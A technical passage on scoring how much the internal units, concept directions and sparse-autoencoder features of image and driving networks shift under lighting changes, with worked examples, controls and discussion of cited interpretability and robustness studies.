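A score of 0 means that the unit does not move when the light changes. For two unrelated scenes the correlation is 0, so a score of 2 means that changing the light moves the unit as much as changing the whole scene. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) derives the same factor of two differently, from the fact that the average squared distance between all pairs of values in a set is twice the set's variance.

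Dividing by the variance v can reverse the order of two units. Unit A has a mean squared change of 0.04 and a variance of 0.05, so its score is 0.8. Unit B has a mean squared change of 0.25 and a variance of 1.25, so its score is 0.2. B typically moves by 0.5 and A by only 0.2, but B is more stable because its movement is less than half of its standard deviation, while A's is nearly nine tenths. If the means and variances match across the two lights, the correlations are 0.9 for B and 0.6 for A.

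Quiroga and colleagues needed this division because the raw variances in their image classifiers were much smaller in the convolutional layers than in the dense ones, so they could not use raw movement to tell which layers were more stable. Their measure, normalized variance, uses a table with one row per image and one column per transformation. It divides the average variance within each row by the average variance within each column. With two lights, it equals half the stability score if v is the average of the variances within each light.

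They describe a unit as approximately invariant when its normalized variance is below 1. This limit is generous, since a value of 0.9 corresponds to a stability score of 1.8 and a correlation of only 0.1. They concede that there is not yet a theory of approximate invariance for interpreting such values. For driving, comparing units with one another makes more sense than declaring any of them invariant.

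A score can exceed 2. A unit that gives +1 for every noon image and −1 for every dusk image has a mean squared change of 4 and a variance of 1, so it scores 4, the maximum when v is computed over the images from both lights. With ten equally common lights, a unit that responds only to the light scores about 2.2. Scores are therefore comparable only between units tested on the same pairs. The scenes also affect the score. For example, a car unit varies little across images of empty motorways, which raises its score.

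### Offset and scatter

A unit can lose 0.5 in every scene at dusk, or gain 0.5 in half the scenes and lose 0.5 in the other half. The mean squared change is 0.25 in both cases, but only the first is easy to repair: an engineer can add 0.5 to every dusk reading. The two kinds of movement separate exactly. If d = z′ − z is the change in one pair, then

mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d.

The first term comes from the common offset, which is the unit's average change across scenes. The second is the scatter, the part of the change that differs from scene to scene. If unit B's average change is −0.4, its offset term is 0.16 and its scatter is 0.09, which add up to 0.25. Recalibrating B by adding a constant would remove the offset and lower its score from 0.2 to about 0.07. If unit A's average change is 0, all of its 0.04 is scatter, and recalibration cannot lower its score of 0.8.

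Recalibration works only if the system can identify the current lighting, which changes gradually between noon and night. The engineer should also estimate the offset on one set of scenes and measure the scatter on another. Otherwise, with only a handful of scenes, the estimated offset will partly fit the scatter, and recalibration will look more effective than it is.

Some of the scatter may come from a change of scale. Suppose a unit has mean 0 and variance 1 at noon, and at dusk gives exactly half its noon value. Its average change is 0, so the whole mean squared change of 0.25 counts as scatter, even though doubling the dusk values would restore every noon value. Fitting a straight line from dusk values to noon values shows how much of the change a correction of offset and scale could remove, and how much is left that simple recalibration cannot fix.

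It is worth calculating the correlation directly, because the formula r = 1 − s/2 assumes equal variances. The same unit has a variance of 1 at noon and 0.25 at dusk, or 0.625 overall, so its stability score is 0.4. The formula would give a correlation of 0.8, but the true correlation is 1.

Quiroga and colleagues call a value equivariant if it changes predictably with the input. A unit with a pure offset is equivariant, but not invariant, to the change in light.

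Two mistakes can hide an offset. One is to subtract dusk from noon in some pairs and noon from dusk in others, which brings the average change near 0. The other is to pool different changes of light. If dusk lowers a unit's value by 0.5 and low sun raises it by 0.5, the pooled average is again 0, and two easily corrected offsets look like scatter. Each change of light therefore needs its own calculation. Quiroga and colleagues' results also support separate tests, because the invariance of their networks changed with the dataset and the type of transformation but hardly changed between random initialisations.

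### Unused units, random draws and the number of pairs

A unit that gives the same value for every image has a mean squared change and a variance of 0, so its score is undefined. Quiroga and colleagues set normalized variance to 1 for such units as a compromise, and to infinity for units that vary only under the transformation. Units that stay at the prior are a common example in variational autoencoders. Their tiny fluctuations can produce almost any ratio, so it is better to list them separately than to include them in an average.

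For a variational autoencoder, the test should use each unit's mean μ rather than the random sample that the decoder receives in training. With σ = 0.5, two samples for the same image have a mean squared difference of 0.5, which would look like a response to lighting even though the lighting hadn't changed.

With n independent pairs whose changes follow a bell curve, the relative standard error of the mean squared change is about √(2/n), or 29 per cent for 24 pairs, 7 per cent for 385 and 3 per cent for 2,304. Quiroga and colleagues measured normalized variance with 24 images and 24 transformations and came within 10.6 per cent of the value for 2,304 of each. With 385 of each, they came within 1.5 per cent. Their errors are smaller partly because every image appeared under many transformations. Measuring a single unit with one pair per scene takes more scenes to reach the same precision.

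Neighbouring video frames are not independent scenes. At five frames a second, 1,000 frames cover just over three minutes of driving, perhaps on a single road. The engineer can estimate a score's uncertainty by recalculating it several times, leaving out a different drive each time.

Statistical significance is a poor substitute for the score. Quiroga and colleagues also tried analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ, with each transformation as a group. It classed almost every unit as not invariant. Given enough images, such a test will detect a shift far too small to matter, and it shows only that the shift exists.

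### Measures for a whole layer

An early convolutional layer can contain hundreds of thousands of values, so engineers often want one number for the whole layer. Each filter produces a grid of values, one for each position in the image. Quiroga and colleagues average the numerator over all positions, average the denominator over all positions, and then divide. Averaging the separate ratios would be more direct, but a few nearly constant positions at the border would dominate the result.

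Cosine similarity is the most common alternative. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so if dusk halves the value of every unit, the similarity is still 1. It is also high for any two vectors that share a large constant part. If every unit has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated scenes have a similarity of about 0.9. *PI-Light* reports values of 0.97 to 0.98 for DINOv2 under changing light, which are hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for unrelated scenes.

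Subtracting each unit's average over the dataset before calculating the cosine removes most of this problem. *Learning robust visual representations* instead normalises the similarity between an image and its altered versions by the image's similarity to other images. This applies the idea behind the stability score to a whole layer, using other scenes as the baseline.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into the study of neural networks in 2019, compares the layer's values over many scenes at once. Let X be the table of values in the first light, with one row per scene and one column per unit, and let Y be the same table in the second light. After subtracting each column's average,

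CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is high if scenes that lie close together in one light also lie close together in the other.

CKA subtracts each unit's mean, so it cannot detect a common offset. It also cannot detect a rotation of the latent space, a swap of two units or a change of sign. If every unit reversed its sign at dusk, CKA would still be 1, while every unit with a mean of 0 would have the worst possible stability score, 4. This tolerance is useful when comparing two separately trained networks, because their units have no common order. It is a serious fault when testing one network under two lights, because the car decoder always reads the same 16 units in the same way.

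Units with a large variance also dominate CKA. Suppose a network laid out like Net2, Plebe and Da Lio's partitioned network, has 32 concept units with a variance of 0.05 each and 96 generic units with a variance of 1.25 each, all uncorrelated. If the change of light scrambled the concept units completely and left the generic ones untouched, CKA would still be above 0.999. Dividing every unit by its standard deviation first would lower it to 0.75, which is at least low enough to show a problem.

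Using too few scenes inflates CKA. For two tables of independent random numbers with 128 columns each, CKA averages about 0.56 with 100 scenes and 0.01 with 10,000.

### Firing rates and published measurements

The earliest of the well-known tests is based on thresholds. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, treat a unit as a detector that fires when its value passes a threshold. The test has four steps:

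1. Set the unit's threshold so that it fires for 1 per cent of random inputs.
2. Find the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
3. Transform those inputs, for example by rotating them, and record the share for which the unit still fires.
4. Divide this share by the 1 per cent from the first step.

A score of 100 means the unit fires for every transformed version of the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a score of 1 means it fires no more often than for random inputs. The denominator keeps a unit that is always active from scoring high.

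They applied the test to a convolutional deep belief network, an early type of image network that learns without labels. They used synthetic striped patterns (gratings) and natural video as inputs.

| Change in the input | Score in layer 1 | Score in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grating, stripes shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Grating, stripes rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 |
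| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

With the threshold at 1 per cent, a score of 19.3 means that the units kept firing in about a fifth of the nearby video frames. The second layer scored higher throughout, but its units also covered a larger patch of the image, 31 pixels across instead of 11. Adding layers to ordinary stacked autoencoders improved the score only modestly. The strength of regularisation, which penalises large weights or activity, mattered more. Among single-layer autoencoders, the score was 25.88 without regularisation and 32.41 with the best setting.

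Goodfellow and colleagues say that a good feature should be unaffected by illumination and suggest that video could be used to test this, but they report results only for movement and rotation. Their video preparation would also have weakened a lighting test, because they rescaled each image's contrast to fill as much of the brightness range as possible. An engineer adapting the test would replace the nearby frames with pairs of images that differ only in lighting, and would omit the rescaling.

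Even then, the threshold would discard most of the information about how far a unit moves. With a threshold of 2, a unit that falls from 5 to 2.5 at dusk counts as perfectly invariant, while one that falls from 2.1 to 1.9 counts as a failure. The test also poorly suits a unit that encodes lane position on a continuous scale, where −1 is as meaningful as +1. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) raises the related objection that the method assumes individual units specialise in particular invariances. In a network that spreads a concept over 16 units, no single unit needs to specialise in this way.

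Quiroga and colleagues compared the firing test with normalized variance on small classifiers of digits and everyday objects. They trained networks on increasingly varied rotations, scalings or shifts of the images, which should make the networks more invariant. Normalized variance detected this increase, mostly in the dense layers, but the firing test often showed less invariance after such training. The formula for the firing test in their paper averages over all images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues use only those that activate the unit most strongly. The poor result may therefore apply only to the altered version of the test.

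How invariance changes with depth depends on the kind of transformation. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes an earlier study of rotated, rescaled and mirrored images in which invariance was greatest in the middle layers. Lighting could follow a different pattern, which is a reason to score several layers of a driving encoder, not just the last.

How closely such measurements track performance depends heavily on what they are divided by. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, studied smooth deformations, which bend an image slightly as if it were printed on rubber. Stability under deformation did not by itself correlate strongly with accuracy. They then divided the network's response to deformations by its response to generic changes to the image. Across 15 network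 designs trained on CIFAR10, a set of small labelled photographs, the test error was about 0.2 times the square root of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.01 goes with an error of about 2 per cent. The lighting equivalent would divide a unit's response to dusk by its response to random noise that alters the pixels by the same total amount. The factor of 0.2 may not carry over to lighting.

Another way to measure the effect of lighting is to train a classifier to identify the lighting from a network's features, as Zhu and colleagues did at each block of their network. They also trained one on ExDark, which contains about 12,000 low-light photographs in ten lighting categories. In their divided network, training had pulled the content part towards the same values for one scene in different lights. The classifier still identified the lighting correctly from the content part for 52.1 per cent of images,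 compared with 48.6 per cent from the much smaller lighting part. Such a classifier can combine many shifts that are each too small to give any unit a bad stability score. It can also rely on the scene, since a photograph of a living room is more likely to show lamplight than moonlight. Lighting pairs prevent the scene from affecting the result in this way, because both images contain the same scene.

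## Comparing concept units with generic units fairly

An engineer can compare concept units with generic units by averaging the stability scores in each group and seeing which average is lower. Concept units can have the lower average without being any better at filtering out lighting changes, for example because some of them hold no information at all. The difference means little until several controls have ruled out such explanations.

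### Units that carry nothing

A collapsed unit, one that stays at the prior for every image, has no meaningful stability score, but a poorly written script may record the score as 0. A group with many collapsed units then looks more stable than it is.

In a variational autoencoder, the engineer can identify these units by their divergence from the prior. A unit whose mean μ varies across images with a standard deviation of 0.05, and whose σ is always 0.99, has an average divergence of about 0.001. A useful unit, whose μ has a variance of 0.9 and whose σ² is 0.1, has an average divergence of about 1.15. The engineer can put a cut-off anywhere between these two values, but should apply the same one to both groups and report how many units it removes from each.

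A unit can pass this check and still be useless for finding cars. If a car unit stored only the scene's brightness, its divergence would be large. Detecting such a unit requires a sensitivity test.

### Response to a car and response to light

In a simulator, the engineer can render one street four times: at noon and at dusk, each time with and without an extra car. The car's shadow and its reflection on the road should come and go with it. The response to the car is then

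q = mean over scenes of (z with car − z without car)² / v

where v is the same variance as in the stability score s. Dividing s by q gives the unit's response to light relative to its response to the car. The variance cancels, so this ratio depends less than s does on how varied the test scenes are. For lane units, the engineer would erase a marking or bend the lane instead of adding a car.

A ratio of 0.5 has no absolute meaning because the ratio depends on the images used. A nearby lorry changes an image more than a distant hatchback does, and midnight changes it more than dusk does. The ratio is therefore useful only for comparing units on the same four sets of images.

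The four images can also show a fault that would not appear in a pair of empty streets. Suppose a car unit gives 0 for the empty street in both lights, 2.0 for the car at noon and 0.8 for the car at dusk. The unit is perfectly stable on the empty street, but its response to the car is 60 per cent lower at dusk than at noon. Lighting pairs for car units must therefore include cars, and the engineer should report q separately for each light.

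Generic units are not assigned a concept, so this test would unfairly penalize a unit that stores the texture of trees. A fairer comparison would use a network without reserved units and test the set of its units that carry information about cars.

### Decoding the time of day

A group of units can reveal the lighting even if each unit shifts only slightly. Suppose dusk shifts every unit by 0.3 of its standard deviation, always in the same direction, and changes nothing else. Each unit then has a stability score of only about 0.09. If the units vary independently and follow bell curves, the best classifier using one unit correctly distinguishes noon from dusk in 56 per cent of images. The best classifier using 16 units is right in 73 per cent, and the best using 96 units is right in 93 per cent.

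The engineer can run this test by training a classifier to predict the time of day from the values of the car units. The groups of car units and generic units must be the same size, since 96 generic units would reveal more about the time of day than 16 car units even if every unit had the same fault. A linear classifier is a sensible start but can miss a change in spread. If a unit stays near 0 at noon and takes values near −2 and +2 equally often at dusk, its average is the same at both times, and only a non-linear classifier would detect the difference.

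No scene may appear in both the classifier's training data and its test data. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) holds out entire driving logs when decoding speed, acceleration and driving commands from a driving network's internal features. It also lowers the score if a second classifier can identify an image's scenario from those features. For time of day, randomly swapping the noon and dusk labels within lighting pairs and retraining the classifier shows what accuracy to expect by chance.

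### Random groups and an undivided network

The average stability score of all 96 generic units is a poor comparison for the average of 16 car units, because averages of small groups vary more. For a fairer comparison, the engineer can draw 1,000 random groups of 16 generic units and average the stability scores in each. If 300 of those groups are more stable than the car units, reserving units for cars has not made them unusually stable.

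Random groups still come from the same divided network, and the division may have changed the generic units too. The network needs information about light to redraw the image, so some units have to encode it. Suppose the units of an undivided network have an average score of 0.40, where lower is steadier, and the division leaves the car units at 0.40 but raises the generic units to 0.60. The car units would then look much better than the generic units, although they are no steadier than units in the undivided network.

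Detecting this requires a second network with the same size, training data and decoders, except that its car and lane decoders read all 128 units. Net1, the ordinary variational autoencoder in Plebe and Da Lio's experiment, would not be enough. It lacks both the division and the training on car and lane maps, so a difference from it could come from either.

In the undivided network, the engineer selects the 16 units that respond most to an added car. The engineer needs to score these units on different scenes from those used to select them, because some will rank highly partly by luck. Both networks also need to be trained several times, since two runs of the same design can differ as much as runs of two different designs.

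### Resampling scenes instead of units

Testing 16 car units on 400 lighting pairs gives 6,400 squared changes, but these are not independent, because a strong shadow in one scene may move most of the car units at once. If the errors in the 16 scores have an average correlation of 0.5, the mean score is about as precise as the mean of two independent scores.

Bootstrapping whole scenes gives an interval for the difference between concept units and generic units. The engineer draws 400 scenes at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates every score and the difference between the groups. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences is the 95 per cent interval. Each draw must use the same scenes for both groups, so that a difficult scene counts against both. If several scenes come from one drive, the engineer should draw whole drives instead.

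### Two worked examples

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe two networks with 16 car units and 96 generic units, each tested on 400 scenes. Lower stability scores are better. The generic units' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in both networks.

| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of car units, before controls | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average score of generic units | 0.60 | 0.60 |
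| Car units that have not collapsed | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average score of those car units | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Range of 95% of random generic groups of equal size | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Average score of equally many car-sensitive units, undivided network | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Response to light divided by response to car, car units | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| The same ratio, undivided network | 1.2 | 0.75 |
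| Time of day decoded correctly, car units | 84% | 58% |
| Time of day decoded correctly, undivided network | 83% | 84% |
| Advantage over undivided network, with 95% interval | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.07) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) |

Network A's car units have no stability advantage over its generic ones once collapsed units are excluded. Six car units have collapsed, and the script gave each a score of 0, which made the car units appear twice as stable. Without those six, their average rises from 0.30 to 0.48, which is within the range of random generic groups. The undivided network's ten most car-sensitive units are just as stable. Dusk also moves the remaining car units more than an added car does, and a classifier can easily predict the time of day from them.

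Network B still has an advantage. All 16 of its car units are in use, their average is far below the range of the random groups, and their lead over the undivided network remains after resampling. They also respond more to cars (q is 0.80, against 0.60 in the undivided network), so a weaker response to everything cannot explain their stability. However, they still carry some lighting information, since 58 per cent is clearly above chance with 800 test images.

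### Concept directions found after training

In an undivided network, information about cars may be spread across many units, and choosing the best 16 could miss much of it. A concept direction, which researchers find after training, can combine all of them. The usual method is the concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018:

1. Collect images with a car and images without one.
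2. Run them through the trained network and record the values in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. It learns one weight for each unit.
4. Scale the list of weights to length 1. This is the concept vector v, which points from "no car" towards "car".
5. For a new image with layer values z, multiply each value by its weight and add the results. The sum, v · z, is the concept value.

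The engineer can then treat the concept value as one more unit and give it a stability score. In the toy network that detected a car when a − b was greater than 1, the concept vector would be (1, −1) divided by √2. The car's a − b was 3 both in sunlight and at dusk, so its concept value is about 2.1 both times, although each unit's value fell by 2 at dusk. A concept can therefore be stable even when the individual units are not.

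The vector v depends on the images used in the first step. If most of the car images show daylight and most of the other images show night, the classifier can separate them by brightness, and v will point partly towards daylight. Each set should contain the same mix of lighting conditions.

Even then, the classifier may learn the surroundings instead of the car. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this on ResNet-50 with 148 kinds of object. For each object, they first trained an ordinary classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second classifier to recognise images that the first had wrongly classified as containing the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second classifier detected it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the first. The two classifiers'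 concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the vectors for two related objects, a sink and a toilet, had a similarity of 0.44.

Their car vector responded to road and vegetation as well as to cars. For some objects, such as buildings, the vectors often relied on an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. They did not test how dusk affects these vectors, but a concept value that depends on the sky would probably change as the sky darkens.

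Replacing the backgrounds with unrelated ones reduced the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers from 0.83 to 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. Vectors trained to match the object's outline scored only 0.63 on the original images, but still 0.59 on the new backgrounds. An engineer comparing concept vectors with concept units should therefore add the same car to images of many streets, so that the background does not predict the correct answer.

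Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to repair the ordinary vectors by subtracting the part they shared with the vectors from the second classifiers. Road and vegetation were much less prominent in pictures generated to activate the repaired car vector. The same method could subtract the part of a concept vector that lies along the average difference between noon and dusk. This would remove the average lighting shift from the concept value but not the variation around it, and it would weaken the response to cars if the car and lighting directions overlapped.

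### How much of the movement lies along the concept

For altered images, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose a measure called augmentation robustness:

R = 1 − mean of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here Δz is the change in the layer's values when the image is altered, and ‖Δz‖ is its length. The fraction is the absolute cosine of the angle between Δz and the concept vector. R is 1 if Δz is perpendicular to the concept vector and 0 if it is parallel.

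The four alterations applied to each image were a horizontal flip, conversion to greyscale, added noise and a new background. Greyscale is the closest to a lighting change because it removes colour, but it leaves every shadow and highlight in place. Changes in brightness and time of day were not tested.

| Concept vector | Flip | Noise | Greyscale | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
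| Ordinary classifier, averaged over positions | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Difference between the two sets' averages | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| Matched to object outlines | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.990 |

Averaging over positions helped with flips and new backgrounds but not with greyscale. This is plausible because a flip mainly moves objects, while losing colour affects them wherever they are. Averaging may not help much with lighting changes either.

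Almost any direction would score near 1 in a large layer, so the high values are not impressive on their own. For a random direction among d values, the average absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)). With the usual input size, the layer in this experiment has about 100,000 values, so a random direction would score about 0.997. The ordinary vectors scored 0.982 for greyscale, so the share of movement along them was about seven times as large as for a random direction. In a latent vector of 128 units, a random direction would score about 0.93. R values from layers of different sizes are not comparable without a random baseline, and the paper's results table doesn't give one.

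R also doesn't measure how far the layer moves. Suppose dusk moves a layer by a distance of 10, of which 0.5 lies along the car vector. R is then 0.95, but if the car value has a standard deviation of only 0.4 across the dataset, its stability score is about 1.6, nearly as bad as for two unrelated scenes. The stability score is therefore the better main result, and R can supplement it by showing what share of the layer's movement affects the concept.

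### Retrained vectors and changing explanations

Retraining a concept vector from a different random start may produce a different vector. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) measures this in three object detectors and three image classifiers. The paper uses "stability" to mean agreement between retrained vectors, not steadiness when the image changes. Its stability score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from 15 training runs, multiplied by their average F1 score, which combines the share of the concept's images that a vector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

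The concepts for the detectors were a person's head, torso and legs. These parts were cut out of photographs and pasted onto random noise, with 80 images per concept for training and 20 for checking. The comparison was between vectors with a separate weight for every channel and position, vectors with one weight per channel, and vectors with one weight per position.

One weight per channel worked best in all three detectors, with top scores of 0.915 for YOLOv5s, 0.882 for Faster R-CNN and 0.909 for SSD. Its advantage over full vectors was largest in early layers. In the first layer examined in YOLOv5s, the full vectors from different runs had an average similarity of 0.346, or an angle of about 70 degrees. With one weight per channel, the similarity was 0.977, or about 12 degrees.

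Mikriukov and colleagues did not test lighting, and body parts pasted onto noise have no common light source to vary. High agreement between runs would not rule out a lighting problem. If every run used the same daytime photographs, all 15 vectors could agree closely and all point partly towards daylight. But a lighting test still requires agreement between runs, because when two runs produce vectors 70 degrees apart, a stability score for one of them is weak evidence about the concept. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 training images per concept, because using 80 usually brought only a marginal improvement.

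Concept values can also explain a decision, as when a driving system lists the concepts behind its steering. In *DRIVE*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied a network that compares each video frame with short written descriptions of driving scenes and chooses its action from the resulting similarities. In this design, called a concept bottleneck, the decision must pass through named concepts. They added noise to the frames and to the network's weights, replaced some descriptions with synonyms, and checked how many of the highest-ranked concepts stayed in the top ranks.

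With image noise of strength 0.08, only 33.6 per cent of the top concepts stayed in that group. The study's own training method raised this to 48.9 per cent by penalising changes in the top concepts and the driving output under small, deliberately unfavourable disturbances. A network could avoid these penalties by giving the same concept values for every frame, so another penalty keeps its concepts close to those of the original network. Excluding collapsed units guards against the same problem.

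Lai and colleagues tested pixel noise, not lighting changes. Pixel noise is independent from one pixel to the next, whereas dusk darkens whole regions together, so the improvement may not carry over. Their results also call for caution because the new method's steering error was 2.317 on clean frames but only 0.667 with noise, and they do not explain why noise should help. The overlap measure is also flawed, since two nearly tied concepts can swap places after a tiny change, while all the concept values can fall by half without changing the list.

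### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors require someone to choose the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring directions in a trained network without labels. The idea behind it is that a network may represent more features than it has units, so that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Unlike the autoencoders described earlier, it redraws the network's internal values instead of the image:

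1. Freeze the driving network and record its values x in one layer for many images.
2. Train an encoder that turns x into a list of features, usually longer than x.
3. Keep the k largest features and set the rest to 0. Other versions penalise activity instead.
4. Multiply each remaining feature by its own direction in the layer, and add the results to obtain an approximation of x. The set of directions is called the dictionary.
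5. Adjust the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the squared error of the approximation.
6. Look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to GTRS and iPAD, two networks that score possible paths for a car. They placed the sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where the network has already combined the camera images with the car's speed and acceleration. Several of the features they found responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour.

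They also tested whether features influence driving. Setting three suspicious features to 0 raised GTRS's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The unmodified network, without a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.524. The car became more cautious, and its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

They did not test lighting. They mention that some features may encode hue, lighting or weather, and that heatmaps, which mark the pixels a feature relies on, cannot show such features well. They also removed whole cameras from the input and recorded which features changed. The same procedure would work with pairs of inputs showing the same scene under different lighting. A feature for a car ahead that also reacts to the car's colour would be a good first test, because dusk changes the colours that reach the camera.

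Most of the controls for concept units also apply to dictionary features. Dead features, which never activate, correspond to collapsed units and should also be excluded. This exclusion is not enough on its own, since the remaining features could be steady because they capture almost nothing. One of Motzkus and Bernhard's smallest dictionaries had no dead features but reproduced only 1.3 per cent of the variance in the layer.

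Keeping only the k largest features can also make a small change look large. Suppose k is 2 and three features have values of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9 at noon. At dusk, only the second changes, falling to 2.8. It drops out of the top two, so its output falls from 3.0 to 0, while the third feature's output jumps from 0 to 2.9. The engineer should therefore also calculate stability scores from the values before the cut, where the only change is 0.2.

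### The effect of dictionary size

The most serious objection to scoring single features is that the features themselves depend on how many the engineer asks for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). For GPT-2, they trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

Adding single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one sometimes reduced the error, because the smaller dictionary had missed something, and sometimes increased it, because the added feature repeated what was already there. A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, split many of them into simpler parts. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The small dictionaries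 were therefore incomplete, and the large ones combined ideas that smaller ones kept separate.

Leask and colleagues use a simple example to explain why a dictionary combines features. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active for each object. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature, so only one has to be active. Because training rewards using few features at a time, a larger dictionary tends to learn the combinations.

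Cars and lighting could combine in the same way. For the same driving network, a small dictionary might learn "car" and "dusk", while a larger one learns "car at noon" and "car at dusk". If half the scenes contain a car, and each of these last two features is 1 when its combination is present and 0 otherwise, both have a stability score of about 2.7, which is worse than the score for unrelated scenes. But their sum is 1 whenever there is a car, in either light, so its score is 0.

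Larger dictionaries may also have features that respond less reliably. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked a language model to write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, and checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 easily interpreted features, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, but the sizes are not fully comparable because they had to exclude about half of the features in dictionaries of 65,000 and 79 per cent in those of one million.

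This work also used only language models, but the risk applies to driving too. The images that activate a feature most strongly may all show cars in daylight. An engineer who names the feature "car ahead" from those images cannot tell whether it also responds to the same cars at night.

Leask and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders can still be useful if researchers choose the size to suit the task. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the size this way for GTRS, measuring how closely single features tracked the car's speed, acceleration and driving command, and how well the network drove when its scoring stage received the autoencoder's approximated values.

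| Features | Active at once | Dead features | Link to the car's own state | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 0.710 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 0.757 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.0% | 0.845 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 0.801 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 0.760 | 0.552 |

They chose a dictionary of 256 features. In larger dictionaries, information about the car's own state spread over more features, and they feared the dictionary would memorise individual scenes. The driving score, however, was highest with 1,024 features. An engineer choosing a size for the task must therefore still decide which measurement represents the task, and none of these measurements tests stability under lighting changes.

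Another approach is to build several sizes into one dictionary. In a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, the first few features must approximate the layer's activations on their own, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on. General features should therefore come first and specific ones later. In Motzkus and Bernhard's tests, up to 23.8 per cent of this version's features were dead, and its features tracked the car's state less closely than the standard version's in four of five settings. The exception was the setting with 1,024 features and 128 active at once.

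For lighting, the engineer can avoid much of the difficulty by scoring groups of features together. A linear classifier trained on one set of scenes to detect cars from all the features combines "car at noon" and "car at dusk" into one concept value. The engineer then scores the stability of that value on lighting pairs from a second set of scenes. Repeating this with 128, 256 and 1,024 features shows how much the result depends on the dictionary. Single features still need a random baseline whose features activate about as often as the car features, because a rarely active feature has a small variance and a few scenes can change its score a lot.

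## Finding out why the features move

A stability score measures how far a unit moves when the light changes but doesn't explain why, and the right repair depends on the cause. If the network normalises its features with unsuitable averages, an engineer can replace the averages without retraining. If the sensor never recorded a car, no change to the network can recover it. At least six causes are plausible in a driving network, and several can affect the same unit at once.

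### Brightness and stored statistics

A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels responds in proportion to the light. Many image networks then rescale each response by batch normalisation:

y = γ (x − m) / σ + β

Here x is the response, m and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are two learned numbers. During training, the network calculates m and σ from the current batch of images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) explains that after training, the network normalises every new batch with fixed values of m and σ from the whole training set.

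Suppose a filter's responses have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in daytime images, and the edge of a lane marking gives a response of 18. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalised value is 2. In a tenth of the light, the same edge gives 1.8, and the normalised value is −2.05. Most networks then set negative values to 0, so the edge disappears from this feature, although the image still contains it. Normalising with the mean and standard deviation of the darker images, 1 and 0.4, would give 2 again.

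This kind of shift occurs throughout whole networks. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on rendered objects under one standard light, then varied the lamp's brightness and colour. In darker images, the average activations shifted in all layers, and accuracy fell quickly as the light differed more from the training condition.

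In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested how much of such a loss comes from the stored statistics. They replaced the stored m and σ with values calculated from photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. All 25 networks tested became more robust, and the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent. Since no learned weight had changed, they infer that the features the network relies on were still present in the images.

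The correction works only when the images share a systematic shift. When Schneider and colleagues mixed images with different distortions, it reduced the error only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. It did not improve large networks pretrained on 3.5 billion images. Networks without batch normalisation also lost accuracy, probably because the same shift affects their ordinary weights, where it is harder to correct.

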